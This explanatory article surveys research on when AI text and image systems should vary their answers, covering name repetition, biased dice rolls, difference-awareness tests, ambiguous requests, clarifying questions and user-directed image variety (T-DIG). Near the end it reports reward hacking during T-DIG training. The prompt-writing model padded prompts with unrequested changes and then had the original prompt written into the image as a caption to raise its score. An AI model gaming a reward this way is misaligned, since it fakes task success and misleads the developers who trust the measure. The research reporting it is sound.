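For example, if 22 of 100 characters are called Elara and all the others have different names, the score is (22 × 21) / (100 × 99), or 4.7%. The actual average was 7.3%. The popularity of names among real people doesn't explain this repetition. In French stories, 16.6% of characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of births in the French register.

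Telling the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help, but banning each model's 20 favourites did. New favourites replaced them, such as Hemlock for Google's Gemma. Mozo Quesada and colleagues stress this replacement, though in their own figures the score still fell to about 1.6%. The worse side effect was that the names became odder. In English stories, the share of characters with names found in American records fell from 52% to 20%.

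A better method has the model write the story with blanks for the names and then propose five sets of names. A separate program counts the names used in earlier stories and picks a set that the model hasn't overused. This reduced the score to 0.4% and kept the names nearly as natural as before, but used 3.3 times as many tokens. The count is necessary because a model that writes one story at a time has no record that it used Elara in someone else's story an hour ago. The method varies only the names, so the stories could still count as the same by *NoveltyBench*'s standard.

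### Dice and other random choices

A user who asks for the roll of a die is asking for an answer that varies, unlike a user who asks for a Spanish-speaking country. A model that always answers "four" isn't simulating a roll, even though four is a possible result. The request also determines how often each answer should appear, since each number on a fair die has a one-in-six chance.

Language models handle such requests poorly. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 distributions, including a weighted coin that should land on one side 70% of the time. When asked for one number at a time, 1,000 times per distribution, ten of the models failed the statistical test on all 15. The models did slightly better when they produced all 1,000 numbers in one reply, with the best model passing 40% of the tests and the median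 model 7%.

The tests were so strict that, with 1,000 flips of the weighted coin, a model would fail if it gave the likelier side about 74% of the time instead of 70%. So the failures show that the numbers were off, but not necessarily by much. Smaller experiments show that the bias can be a preference for a particular option. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models that had to choose evenly between "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire" tended to favour "up", and using larger models didn't solve the problem.

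*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes how a model can reason correctly about a coin's probabilities and still produce biased flips. One remedy is to let the model run a short program that makes the random choice. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this approach among existing fixes.

Jain and colleagues' method doesn't solve this problem, because it tells the model to give "a different pseudo-random option" each time. Five rolls of a real die are all different only about 9% of the time (720 ÷ 7,776), so a system that always produces five different numbers maximizes variety but doesn't simulate a die accurately.

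This weakness also affects image systems that use a language model to rewrite prompts. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write prompts for pictures of a person in a coat, with gender and ethnicity in the proportions of the American census. The models systematically missed the targets. A developer who wants women in half the pictures should therefore let ordinary software choose the gender and leave only the wording to the language model.

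### Questions where groups differ

Text systems can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a factual difference between groups. Wang and colleagues report that Claude described military fitness requirements as the same for men and women, and that Gemini recommended Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China.

The casting example is less clear-cut than it looks. The last emperor, Puyi, was a particular man, but many actors could play him, and a production might deliberately cast against his ethnicity, as *Hamilton* did with the founding fathers. Someone who asks for a suggestion without mentioning such a plan probably expects an actor who could pass for Puyi.

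To study the problem systematically, the researchers wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets of 2,000. In each set, half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half call for treating them alike. The sets also divide by what the answer depends on:

- Four are descriptive and ask about facts, including religious populations, the make-up of occupations, American law and persecution that could support an asylum claim. One question asks whether a synagogue may limit its search for an executive director to Reform Jews, which the law allows.
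- Four are normative and depend on values. They ask which of two assumptions or statements is more harmful, which groups need more help to enter an occupation, and who should avoid wearing, for example, a Lakota war bonnet.

Two scores measure the results. Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes between the groups, out of the 1,000 that call for it. Let W be the number of questions on which it wrongly favours one group, out of the 1,000 that call for equal treatment. Then

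difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

For example, a model with A = 600 and W = 200 scores 0.60 on difference awareness and 0.75 on contextual awareness. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on difference awareness. One that distinguishes groups correctly whenever it should, but also distinguishes them whenever it shouldn't, scores 1 on difference awareness and 0.5 on contextual awareness. Random guessing gives a third on both.

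Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o did best on established fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Existing tests were unlikely to reveal this, because 32 of the 37 the researchers reviewed treat any difference between groups as a fault.

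The researchers tested three of the larger models with four common instructions for reducing bias, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. The set about asylum was an exception. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to "neither" after being told to be fair.

The drops were much larger on the normative questions, where a "wrong" answer may reflect a disagreement about values. Someone who opposes affirmative action could answer every question about it "incorrectly" without getting any fact wrong. The smaller drops on descriptive questions are therefore better evidence that the instructions backfire. Even these questions are limited. Many concern the United States, and the legal set has only 66 situations for each half, each reworded about 15 times.

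### A dispute about the cause

Models that fail these questions may still recognise differences between groups. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models default to treating groups equally because that is easier than working out which differences matter. They tested a two-stage prompt in which the model first decides whether group membership is relevant to the question, then answers it.

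They used only the four normative sets because a wrong answer to a factual question might just reflect missing knowledge, so their explanation hasn't been tested on factual questions. They tested ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. Among five prompting methods, the two-stage prompt produced the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

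But it often did so by making models distinguish between groups too readily. On the affirmative action questions, GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness rose from 77% to 90%, while its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. It must therefore have answered only about 140 of the 1,000 equal-treatment questions correctly, down from about 440. In the first stage, it had judged group membership relevant for 97% of the questions, though it was relevant for only 50%.

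Another experiment counts against a simple version of the explanation, in which the missing step is deciding whether groups differ. When the researchers replaced that first-stage decision with the correct one or its opposite, the final answers on the two sets about harmful statements often changed little. If the step were missing, a wrong decision should have harmed the answers more. In seven of the models, the researchers also found groups of artificial neurons associated with equal treatment and with recognising differences, and switching them off weakened the corresponding behaviour. This supports the claim that models can represent both principles, but not that they can tell when to apply each.

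### Speaking as one member of a group

The prompt "Answer this survey as a retired farmer from Iowa" can produce both mistakes at once. Facts about the group make some answers more likely than others, but retired farmers in Iowa disagree about most things. This matters when researchers use language models in place of human participants and ask the same question hundreds of times.

Suppose 70% of a group supports a policy. A hundred simulated members should include about 30 who don't. If the model gives the most likely answer every time, all hundred will support it. Each reply is believable on its own, but together the replies overstate the group's support.

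Getting the average right isn't enough either. If half the group answers 1 on a five-point scale and half answers 5, the average is 3. A hundred simulated members who all answer 3 match that average, even though nobody in the group answered 3. Researchers therefore also need to compare how widely the answers spread.

Angelina Wang, who led the work on difference awareness, argued in a 2025 paper with Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson that models used in place of human participants can "misportray and flatten" identity groups. They flatten a group by leaving out the disagreement within it and misportray it by getting its views wrong, which could happen if a model has learned about the farmers mostly from people who aren't farmers. Telling a model to avoid stereotypes might not fix this, since it could make the farmer sound like everybody else.

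The experiments with coins and random numbers suggest that telling a model the correct proportions won't reliably help, and *Flipping Against All Odds* warns that this kind of bias could skew simulated surveys. Software could instead assign each simulated farmer a view, with 70 supporting the policy and 30 opposing it, and the model could then put that view into words. But the researcher would have to know those proportions already, and so would have little need for the survey.

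## Working out which reading is meant

A system has to work out what the user meant before it can decide whether to vary its answer. The wording of the request and the situation both provide cues. Each row of this table changes one cue and keeps the rest of the request as similar as possible.

| Cue | Requests | Usual difference |
|---|---|---|
| Article | "Draw a mayor" / "Draw the mayor" | Any mayor / one particular mayor |
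| Number | "Suggest a name for my cat" / "Suggest names for my cat" | One answer / several |
| Restricting phrase | "Draw an astronaut" / "Draw an astronaut who walked on the Moon in July 1969" | Any astronaut / Armstrong or Aldrin |
| Proper name | "Draw a queen" / "Draw Queen Victoria" | Any queen / one woman |
| Verb | "Explain how the mammoth died" / "Explain how the mammoth died out" | One animal / the species |
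| Earlier mention | "Draw the doctor asleep" as a first message / after a picture of a doctor | Unclear / the same doctor |
| Purpose | "Draw a nurse" for a stock photo / for a lesson on the Crimean War | Any nurse / a nurse of the 1850s |

The choice between "a" and "the" shows whether the user expects the system to know who or what they mean. It is a weaker guide to whether they mean an individual or a kind. "Draw the lion", for example, could be a request for one animal or for the species.

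Whether a request uses the singular or plural is a good guide to how many answers the user expects, but not to how many are correct, because people choose one or the other before they know the answer. For example, "Which countries border Portugal?" has only one correct answer, Spain.

A plural without an article, such as "tigers", can signal a generalisation, but often doesn't. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025), in *MGen*, searched web pages and academic papers for English sentences that start with such a plural and have a present-tense verb. A classifier accepted 3.2 million of the 14.3 million candidates as generic, or 22%. The true share is probably higher, since the classifier also rejected garbled text and the researchers used a strict threshold. But some sentences that fit the pattern aren't generalisations, such as "blue arrows indicate acceleration", which describes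 the arrows in one diagram.

How much a restricting phrase narrows the answer depends on the facts. The phrase about July 1969 leaves two men, while "an astronaut who plays chess" leaves gender as open as "an astronaut" does. In statements, a restricting phrase can turn a generalisation into a report about a few individuals, as in "all tigers in the cage are male". But Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues also discuss a sentence about bees in the forests of Catalonia feeding on lavender, which is still a generalisation.

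A proper name is the most reliable cue, but it doesn't always settle what the picture should look like. "James Bond" names one character, but several actors have played him. Some names also refer to a kind of product rather than a single handset, as "the iPhone" does when someone asks whether the iPhone was the first smartphone.

Some verbs are nearly as reliable. "Die out", like "is extinct", usually indicates a kind, but the Spanish Habsburgs, who died out in 1700, were a particular family. Verbs of feeling are less reliable. *Noun Phrase Reference in Japanese-to-English Machine Translation* (Bond, Ogura and Kawaoka, 1995) describes a program with a rule that the object of a verb such as "like" is a kind, but notes that "I like the elephant" can be about one elephant.

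Once the system has drawn a doctor, "draw the doctor asleep" almost certainly means the same doctor. A second mention is harder to recognise when the wording changes. Murata and Nagao's *An Estimate of Referent of Noun Phrases in Japanese Sentences* describes a program that links a noun to an earlier one if their descriptions are compatible. On new text, 79% of its links were correct, and it found 77% of the links it should have made. In one folk tale, an old man shelters in a hole at the base of a huge cedar tree nearby. The story later mentions "the hole at the base of the cedar tree", which the program wrongly treated as a second hole.

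An earlier mention also doesn't mean that the user has a real person in mind. Someone who says "I need a CEO for this panel, and the CEO should be funny" would accept any funny CEO.

Purpose can override the other cues. A history teacher who asks for a nurse in a Crimean War hospital might want a modern nurse, so that the class can say what is wrong. But users often don't state their purpose, and a stated purpose can still leave two readings. If "draw a nurse" is for the card of a retiring colleague who was a nurse, it might mean that colleague or any cartoon nurse.

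### What silence suggests

These cues often don't settle a detail that the user never mentioned, such as the doctor's gender. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how listeners interpret such omissions in lectures at Harvard in 1967. He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, which includes giving as much information as the conversation needs and no more. For "draw a doctor", the reasoning goes like this:

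1. The user didn't give the doctor's gender.
2. Adding "female" or "male" would have taken one word.
3. A cooperative user who cared about the gender would have added it.
4. So the user probably doesn't mind, and the gender is open.

Grice called a conclusion like this an implicature. It isn't part of what the words mean, so the user can add "she should be a woman" without contradicting the request.

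The third step assumes that the user could easily have expressed the detail. Someone who wants a picture that looks like their late grandfather may type only "an old man in a garden", because a face is hard to put into words.

The reasoning also fails when the user thinks the detail is too obvious to mention. Grice's advice to say no more than necessary then leads to the same omission. Hardly anyone types "a male pope" or "a white German soldier from 1943", even when that is what they expect to see.

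Both causes can operate in the same group of users. Suppose 100 people want a picture of a nurse: 50 don't mind the nurse's gender, 40 want a woman and 10 want a man. All 10 who want a man say so, because they expect to get a woman otherwise, but only 10 of the 40 who want a woman say so. The other 80 just type "a nurse". Grice's inference is correct for 50 of them, or about 63%, but the other 30 want a woman and would be disappointed by a picture of a man. A picture of a woman would suit all 80. These numbers are invented, but caption writers similarly leave out details that people expect, such as the colour of a yellow banana.

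One way to check whether the user took a missing detail for granted is to add it and see whether it sounds redundant. "A male pope" does, so the user presumably assumed the pope would be male. "A female nurse" may also sound redundant to someone who expects nurses to be women, so the check picks up stereotypes as well as facts. The system needs facts about popes and nurses to tell which is which. Even users who pictured a woman may not specifically want one, and may be perfectly happy with a male nurse.

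### Teaching machines the difference

Researchers have mostly tested whether machines can identify these readings in ordinary sentences, not in requests. *Decomposing Generalization* (Govindarajan, Van Durme and White, 2019) collects judgements on 37,146 phrases from English web text. Crowd workers marked whether each phrase referred to a particular thing, a kind or something abstract, with more than one answer allowed, and rated their confidence in each answer. They judged that "registration" in "some places do the registration right at the hospital" referred to both a particular thing and a kind.

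The workers often disagreed, especially when they were less confident. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their estimated agreement about kinds was 0.51 when both workers were fully confident and 0.12 when at least one had no confidence. Their estimated agreement about particular reference was 0.77 and 0.21 under the same conditions.

The researchers then trained models to predict the ratings, using ELMo, a forerunner of today's language models. The best correlations on test sentences were 0.59 for particular reference, 0.49 for kinds and 0.57 for abstract reference. But the models' average error was only about 15% smaller than that from always guessing the median rating.

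The models relied heavily on part of speech and treated nearly every name and pronoun as particular, so they missed that "the iPhone" can be a product line and that "you" in "you can take a romantic walk" means anyone. Govindarajan and colleagues also count the models' reading of "the US Marines took most of Fallujah" as an error, because the workers had labelled the Marines a kind. That label is debatable, since the Marines are one organisation and particular units did the fighting.

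Collacciani and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no questions with a slider from "a particular X" to "all X". Thirty people rated each of 324 nouns in context, and another thirty rated how abstract each one was. The average ratings predicted experts' labels of "generic" or "non-generic" with 80% accuracy.

Some of the mismatches may come from the experts' labels. The experts labelled "countries" generic in a sentence about what Asian countries have tended to do and non-generic in one about how many countries abolished the monarchy, but the two scored almost the same, 0.59 and 0.57. The reliability of the slider ratings (out of 1) was 0.97 for averages of thirty people but only 0.52 for one person, so a developer who has a single person label each request will get much noisier data.

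Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues' classifier works on millions of sentences and is fairly accurate. When two people checked 300 sentences that it had accepted as generic, 87% of their labels were "generic". But it processes one sentence at a time, so it can't use earlier mentions or the purpose of the text.

Other tests measure how well models reason from generics. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 language models on 20 patterns of reasoning. In one pattern, a model is given "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat" and has to answer whether it can reasonably conclude that Chuck is cute. The correct answer is yes, although Chuck might be an exception. On the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%, while seven models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing and three scored far below it.

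Asking the models to reason step by step often made them less accurate. Among those that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, though both versions of GPT-4o improved. The models sometimes treated any exception as proof that a generic statement was false.

A further experiment tested whether models distinguish "cats" from "all cats". It used the Chuck pattern but asked whether the conclusion follows deductively, meaning with no possible exceptions. The correct answer is no for "Cats are cute" and yes for "All cats are cute". On average, the models said yes about 75% of the time in both cases. They may have read "cats" as "all cats", or just tended to say yes.

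The first mistake would matter for requests, because a system that turned "German soldiers in 1943 were white" into a rule without exceptions would reject an accurate picture of a soldier from the Indian Legion. But these models are from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, and far more capable ones have replaced them. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model can tell that a phrase is generic. Jain and colleagues' test, in which models sorted actual requests into categories, comes closer to measuring this.

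### Languages without articles

The Japanese word "inu" can mean "a dog", "the dog" or "dogs", depending on the context, so anyone translating it into English has to choose. Early translation programs tried to do this by rule. Bond and colleagues' program first treats a noun as referring to something particular, but later rules can change that. For example, it treats the subject of "die out" as a kind, and does the same with "women" in "a magazine aimed at women". If the noun comes with "this" or a number, the program treats it as particular again.

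In a test on newspaper text, the rules raised the share of noun phrases with the right article and number from 65% to 77%. The share of sentences with no such errors rose only from 5% to 15%, because the average sentence had seven noun phrases. If each is right 77% of the time, all seven will be right in about 16% of sentences (0.77⁷). These figures are based on an independent English speaker's assessment. Bond and colleagues had put their own success rate at 92%, so even deciding which article is right is partly a matter of judgement.

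Murata, Uchimoto and colleagues, in *A Machine-Learning Approach to Estimating the Referential Properties of Japanese Noun Phrases*, describe a system in which 86 rules award points to three readings: indefinite, definite and generic. Their example is "kudamono", or "fruit", in a sentence that means "The fruit that we picked yesterday tastes delicious":

| Clue | Indefinite | Definite | Generic |
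|---|---|---|---|
| The topic marker "wa", with a verb not in the past tense | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| An adjective as the predicate | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Four clues in "that we picked yesterday" | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| A common noun | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 9 | 7 |

The system correctly chooses the definite reading. Without "that we picked yesterday", the generic reading would score higher, 7 points to 5, and the sentence would mean that fruit in general tastes delicious.

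The rules were right for 68.9% of nouns in new text when the researchers set the weights by hand. A program that always answered "definite" would have done almost as well, because 68.4% of the nouns were definite. When a program learned the weights from examples, overall accuracy rose to 72.1%, but it recognised only 3 of the 58 generic nouns. Giving rare readings more weight in training raised that to 37 but lowered overall accuracy to 69.1%.

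People can often work out a missing article from the surrounding text. Bond and colleagues cite a small study in which people restored deleted articles to English text with about 95% accuracy. But a short request has little surrounding text. The Japanese request "Isha o kaite", or "draw doctor", could mean any doctor, several doctors or the one in the user's story.

If a system translates this request into English before drawing, the translator has to choose "a doctor", "the doctor" or "doctors", so that choice isn't evidence of what the user meant. Developers can pass along the original request and the conversation with the translation so that the system doesn't rely on the translator's choice. Japanese speakers can add "sono" ("that") for a doctor they have already mentioned or "hitori no" ("one") for a single doctor. These words are optional, so the absence of "sono" is weaker evidence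 of the user's intention than "a" is in English.

### Tests that come close

No published test appears to change only the article and number in a request and measure how much the answers vary. Several experiments have changed articles for other reasons.

*Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) tested Stable Diffusion 2 and AltDiffusion on English prompts with "a", "the" and "my", and on Chinese prompts with and without a phrase meaning "one". The wording had little effect. This doesn't show whether the models treat "the dog" as one particular animal, because the study measured how well they covered each concept, such as a dog or a ship, and a model can draw a recognisable dog every time either way.

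In *A Visual Tour Of Current Challenges In Multimodal Language Models*, Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2022) tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws a single thing when an article indicates one. They used nouns with the same singular and plural form, as in "An aircraft performing an air show", and judged by eye that the pictures failed to show just one. Another of their prompts, "The dog is guiding the sheep", is a poor test because "the sheep" can mean a whole flock.

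Language models do respond to articles in some ways. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which BERT, an early language model, completed "a hammer is a" with words such as "tool", and "a hammer is an" with words such as "object". This shows that BERT had learned which article goes before a vowel, but not what articles mean.

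Popes would be a good subject for the missing test. A developer could request "a pope", "the Pope" and "popes" a hundred times each, changing nothing else, and compare the faces. A model that distinguished these prompts would draw the same man every time for "the Pope", various men for "a pope" and more than one man per picture for "popes". The developer would have to turn off prompt rewriting, since a rewriter could add the Pope's name, and the image model could then draw the right man even if it ignored the word "the".

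## Choosing between one answer, several answers and a question

Cues such as articles, dates and earlier messages usually make one meaning more likely but not certain. A user who types "draw a knight" may be thinking of a fantasy game, where a knight can be a man or a woman, or of medieval Europe, where a knight would almost always have been a man. The system can draw a mixed set, draw only men, or ask which the user means.

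The best choice depends on how likely each reading is and how much each mistake would cost. The calculation needs four numbers:

- p is the probability that the user means an open kind, in this case a knight of either sex.
- a is the cost of giving a range to someone who meant something fixed.
- b is the cost of giving one fixed answer to someone who meant an open kind.
- c is the cost of asking, mostly in the user's time and patience.

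To keep things simple, assume that a right answer costs nothing and that a question always leads to one. The rule then takes four steps:

1. A range is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)a.
2. A fixed answer is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is pb.
3. A range is therefore better than a fixed answer when (1 − p)a < pb. Adding pa to both sides gives a < p(a + b), or p > a/(a + b).
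4. Asking costs c whatever the user meant, so it is best when c is less than both (1 − p)a and pb. That happens when p is between c/b and 1 − c/a.

With invented penalties of a = 10, b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold in step 3 is 10/12, or about 0.83. Asking is best when p is between 0.5 and 0.9.

| p | Cost of a mixed set | Cost of only men | Cost of a question | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
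| 0.3 | 7 | 0.6 | 1 | Only men |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1.2 | 1 | Question |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1 | Question |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 | Mixed set |

With these values, the 0.83 threshold matters only for a system that can't ask a question. At that threshold, a mixed set and a set of men have the same expected loss, ab/(a + b), or about 1.67. If asking had a higher loss than that, it wouldn't be the best choice at any value of p.

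### A textbook and a mood board

The same request can call for different behaviour when the costs change. In a history textbook, a wrongly varied set of knights could teach pupils something false. On a mood board, a collage that designers use to explore ideas, an unsuitable picture is easy to ignore, but four pictures of the same sort of knight defeat the purpose. These costs are also invented:

| Use | a | b | c | A range beats a fixed answer when | Asking is best when |
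|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History textbook | 20 | 2 | 1 | p > 0.91 | p is between 0.5 and 0.95 |
| Mood board | 1 | 4 | 1 | p > 0.2 | Never |

If p is 0.6 in both cases, the system should ask the textbook editor a question and give the designer a mixed set straight away. In practice, knowing the purpose would also change p, since the textbook editor is more likely than the designer to want a medieval knight.

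### What the costs leave out

So far this analysis includes only the effects on the user, but a misleading picture would mostly harm the textbook's readers. A developer can account for these readers by raising *a*, although it's hard to say by how much.

Effects that build up across users are harder to account for. A user who will accept any doctor loses nothing when the system draws a man. That makes b zero and the threshold a/(a + b) equal to 1, so a system that considered one request at a time would never have a reason to show a range. The harm comes from millions of such pictures together. Developers could add a small amount to b for each picture. If a is 10, adding 0.5 lowers the threshold from 1 to about 0.95. But the formula doesn't supply that amount, so developers would have to judge how much it matters that most of the pictures show men.

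The rule also counts a mixed set as completely wrong when the user meant something fixed. If two of the four knights are men, someone who wanted a medieval knight can use one of those and ignore the rest. That might reduce a from 10 to 2, which lowers the threshold to 0.5 and leaves no value of p at which asking is better than both alternatives. But a partly correct set doesn't always help. Gemini's set of German soldiers included a white man and still caused an outcry.

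A question can also fail to settle what the user wants. Suppose p is 0.6 and 30% of users can't say which knight they want, so the system draws men for them by default. Under the original penalties, asking has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 1.36, compared with 1.2 for drawing men without asking.

A question is also more annoying in the middle of a task than at the start. Researchers were already working on this problem in the 2000s. In *Who's Asking For Help?*, Hui and Boutilier used probabilities to represent an assistant's uncertainty about what a user needs and how they like to interact. In *The Need for an Interaction Cost Model in Adaptive Interfaces*, Hui, Gustafson and colleagues argued that most assistants built on decision theory ignored many factors that matter to their users.

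A system has more than three options in practice, and it can combine them:

| Option | A possible response to "draw a knight" | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with the assumption stated | A medieval man, with a note offering a fantasy knight instead | The user may not read the note |
| A varied set | Two men and two women | Some pictures may be useless |
| A question | "Medieval or fantasy?" | The user has to wait, and may not know |
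| Remembered preferences | A woman in fantasy armour, because the user liked one last week | The user may want something else today |
| A control for variation | An ordinary set, which the user can then vary by armour or gender | The user has to do some of the work |

### Guessing and stating the assumption

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, gives similar advice without equations. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The assistant should first try to fill gaps from the conversation or from trusted sources, as the system above did by looking up historical facts before drawing. It should then usually attempt an answer and mention what would improve it, unless the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious or the task is too unclear.

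The document's examples show where OpenAI draws the line:

| Request | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Assume Rochester, New York, and invite a correction |
| The roster of "the giants" | Ask which team, or cover them all; use a remembered favourite team if there is one |
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about tone and memories |
| Python code to translate into JavaScript, with only code in the reply | Translate it and state the assumed environment in a comment |
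| Questions to ask "my nurse" | Answer without assuming the nurse's gender |

Rochester and the Giants are both ambiguous names, but OpenAI wants a guess for Rochester and a question for the Giants. The decision rule can explain the difference. Suppose a wrong guess is three times as bad as asking a question. If 90% of users mean the Rochester in New York, guessing is on average only 0.3 times as bad as asking, so guessing is better. If only half of those who ask about the Giants mean the San Francisco baseball team, guessing is 1.5 times as bad as asking, so a question is better. The numbers are invented, but they show why "ask whenever a name is ambiguous" is a poor rule.

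The nurse example is different because the user is talking about one particular person, whose gender the assistant doesn't know. Offering a range of nurses would make no more sense than guessing the gender. The recommended answer uses "your nurse" and avoids "her".

Stating an assumption makes a mistake easier to fix. With the original penalties and p at 0.6, drawing only men has an expected penalty of 1.2 and asking has a penalty of 1. If reading a short note adds 0.1 and the note halves the penalty for a wrong guess, the total falls to 0.1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.7, which is lower than either. But the user has to see the note before the mistake does any damage. In OpenAI's example, a text message meant for someone's spouse goes to an ex, and a note afterwards wouldn't help.

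OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and again in August 2026. The summaries in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this advice. The August revision clarifies how assistants should treat false or unsupported premises, guidance that presumably covers a request to draw the present king of France.

The release notes describe the Model Spec as a document about intended behaviour, so it isn't evidence of how often ChatGPT asks clarifying questions. This part of it has no example of a picture request. In most of its examples, the assistant has to find one intended meaning, or the user would want to supply missing details. Neither fits "draw a CEO", where the user may have no further details in mind. A note reading "I assumed you wanted a man" would be accurate but odd, and it wouldn't change how many of the CEOs drawn across all users are men.

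### Choosing what to ask

Even a short request leaves dozens of details open, and a system that asked about all of them would be tedious to use. *Clarification Budgets* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post about AI agents, suggests asking when two readings are equally likely and guessing when one of them is 95% likely.

Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, turned a similar idea into a working image assistant called APE. For each detail it could ask about, APE estimates

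value of the question = α × H

H is the entropy of the possible answers, and α is how much the detail affects whether the picture suits the user. If two answers are equally likely, H is 1. If one of them has a probability of 95%, H is 0.29, so the question would need to be about a detail more than three times as important to have the same value.

Entropy doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be, however. Suppose a system is 95% sure that a user wants a mixed set of knights, but giving a mixed set to a user who wanted a historical illustration would mean a loss of 100. The expected loss from giving the set is then 5, so a question with a loss of 1 is worth asking even though the entropy is low. The blog post accounts for this elsewhere by recommending much more confidence before looking up surgical records than before suggesting a song.

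In APE, the questions are themselves small sets of pictures. Wen and colleagues describe a hiker who asks for "an app icon for hiking":

1. The system asks what the main element should be and shows pictures of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails.
2. The user clicks on one, or chooses "Other" and describes something else.
3. The system adds the choice to a list of requirements, which the user can edit, and picks the next question.
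4. When the user is satisfied with the list, a language model turns it into a prompt and the image model draws the icon.

The pictures in each question share the same random seed and settings, so they differ mainly in the detail the question is about. This lets people choose something they would struggle to describe, such as a style of lighting.

The researchers first tested APE with a language model playing the user. One test used 29 professional design tasks, such as logos and posters, and measured how closely the final pictures resembled a target:

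| Method | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|
| The original prompt | 0.471 |
| Automatic rewriting, with no questions | 0.513 |
| Questions that a language model chose | 0.596 |
| Questions that APE's formula chose | 0.613 |

Most of the improvement came from asking questions at all. The formula helped the system reach good results after fewer questions, but it added little to the final score, and the margins of error were much wider than the gap between the last two methods.

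Questions also helped some tasks more than others, raising the score by 85% for interior design but by only 7% for landmark buildings. Wen and colleagues suggest that the image model had already learned what famous landmarks look like. If so, questions help least when the facts already determine the answer. But the landmark pictures also started with the highest score, so they had less room to improve.

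In a study with 128 people working on tasks of their own, those who used APE rated their pictures as 19.8% closer to what they wanted than those who wrote and revised prompts by hand did, and they reported no extra workload. Some discovered preferences they hadn't been able to put into words. *Enhancing Intent Understanding for Ambiguous prompt* (2025) also reports that adapting to the user during a dialogue can reduce the number of adjustments.

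These results support asking good questions, but they don't show when a system should ask a question instead of offering a range of answers. APE relies entirely on questions, and its users had a design task they cared about. Someone who wants a quick picture of a doctor for a slide may put up with one question at most. Asking without adding work may also be harder for text assistants, because people can compare five pictures at a glance but have to read five paragraphs.

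### Letting users say what should vary

A system that shows a range of answers still has to choose what should vary. In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) showed people pictures of "people sitting at a table with laptops and books". One person wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted the people to be doing different things, and a third wanted different ethnicities. A set that satisfied one could look repetitive to the other two.

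T-DIG, which the researchers describe in a paper from October 2026, lets the user decide:

1. The user types a prompt and sees an ordinary set of pictures. If these are varied enough, the process stops there.
2. Otherwise, the user writes what should vary, such as "dog breeds", or picks a suggestion.
3. The user chooses how many pictures to make, from 2 to 16, and how strongly they should differ.
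4. A language model writes a separate prompt for each picture, or a separate instruction for editing each existing one.
5. The user accepts the result or asks for another round.

The image model itself doesn't change, so the method works with commercial models whose inner workings are secret. The researchers trained only the language model that writes the prompts. They rewarded it for variety in the requested respect, which they measured with the Vendi score. This gives the effective number of different pictures in a set, from 1 if they are all alike to K if all K pictures differ completely. The reward rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

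variety = (effective number − 1) / (K − 1)

With the image model Qwen-Image, ordinary sets of four pictures scored 0.124, equivalent to about 1.4 different pictures. T-DIG's sets scored 0.379, equivalent to about 2.1. Across four image models, T-DIG raised the score by a factor of 2.3 on average, while the pictures' match with the original prompt fell by less than 2%.

A competing method, CADS, adds random noise to the image model's representation of the prompt. Its sets of images were sometimes as varied overall as T-DIG's, but much less of that variety was in what the user had asked about, so more variety overall doesn't guarantee the kind a user wants.

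Training for variety alone nearly doubled the variety score, but the pictures stopped matching the prompts, and the score for matching fell from 0.865 to 0.228. When the researchers added a penalty for poor matches, the language model began to write prompts that averaged 123 words and were full of changes nobody had requested. After they penalised length too, it raised its score by having the original prompt written inside the picture as a caption. A final penalty, based on a model of human preferences, fixed this.

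Because the researchers trained T-DIG on the same measure of variety that they used to test it, the human ratings are better evidence. They collected 405 requests from 58 people and had other people rate the results from 1 to 10 for variety in the requested respect:

| Method | Average rating for variety, depending on the image model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sets | 2.4–3.9 |
| CADS | 3.9–5.1 |
| T-DIG before training | 5.6–6.9 |
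| T-DIG after training | 7.4–8.3 |

Ordinary sampling and CADS could not use the request for variation, so it isn't surprising that they lost. The comparison with the untrained version is more useful because that version received the same request. The untrained version achieved more than half of the improvement over ordinary sets, so a developer could get much of the benefit by letting users say what should vary and passing that to an ordinary language model.

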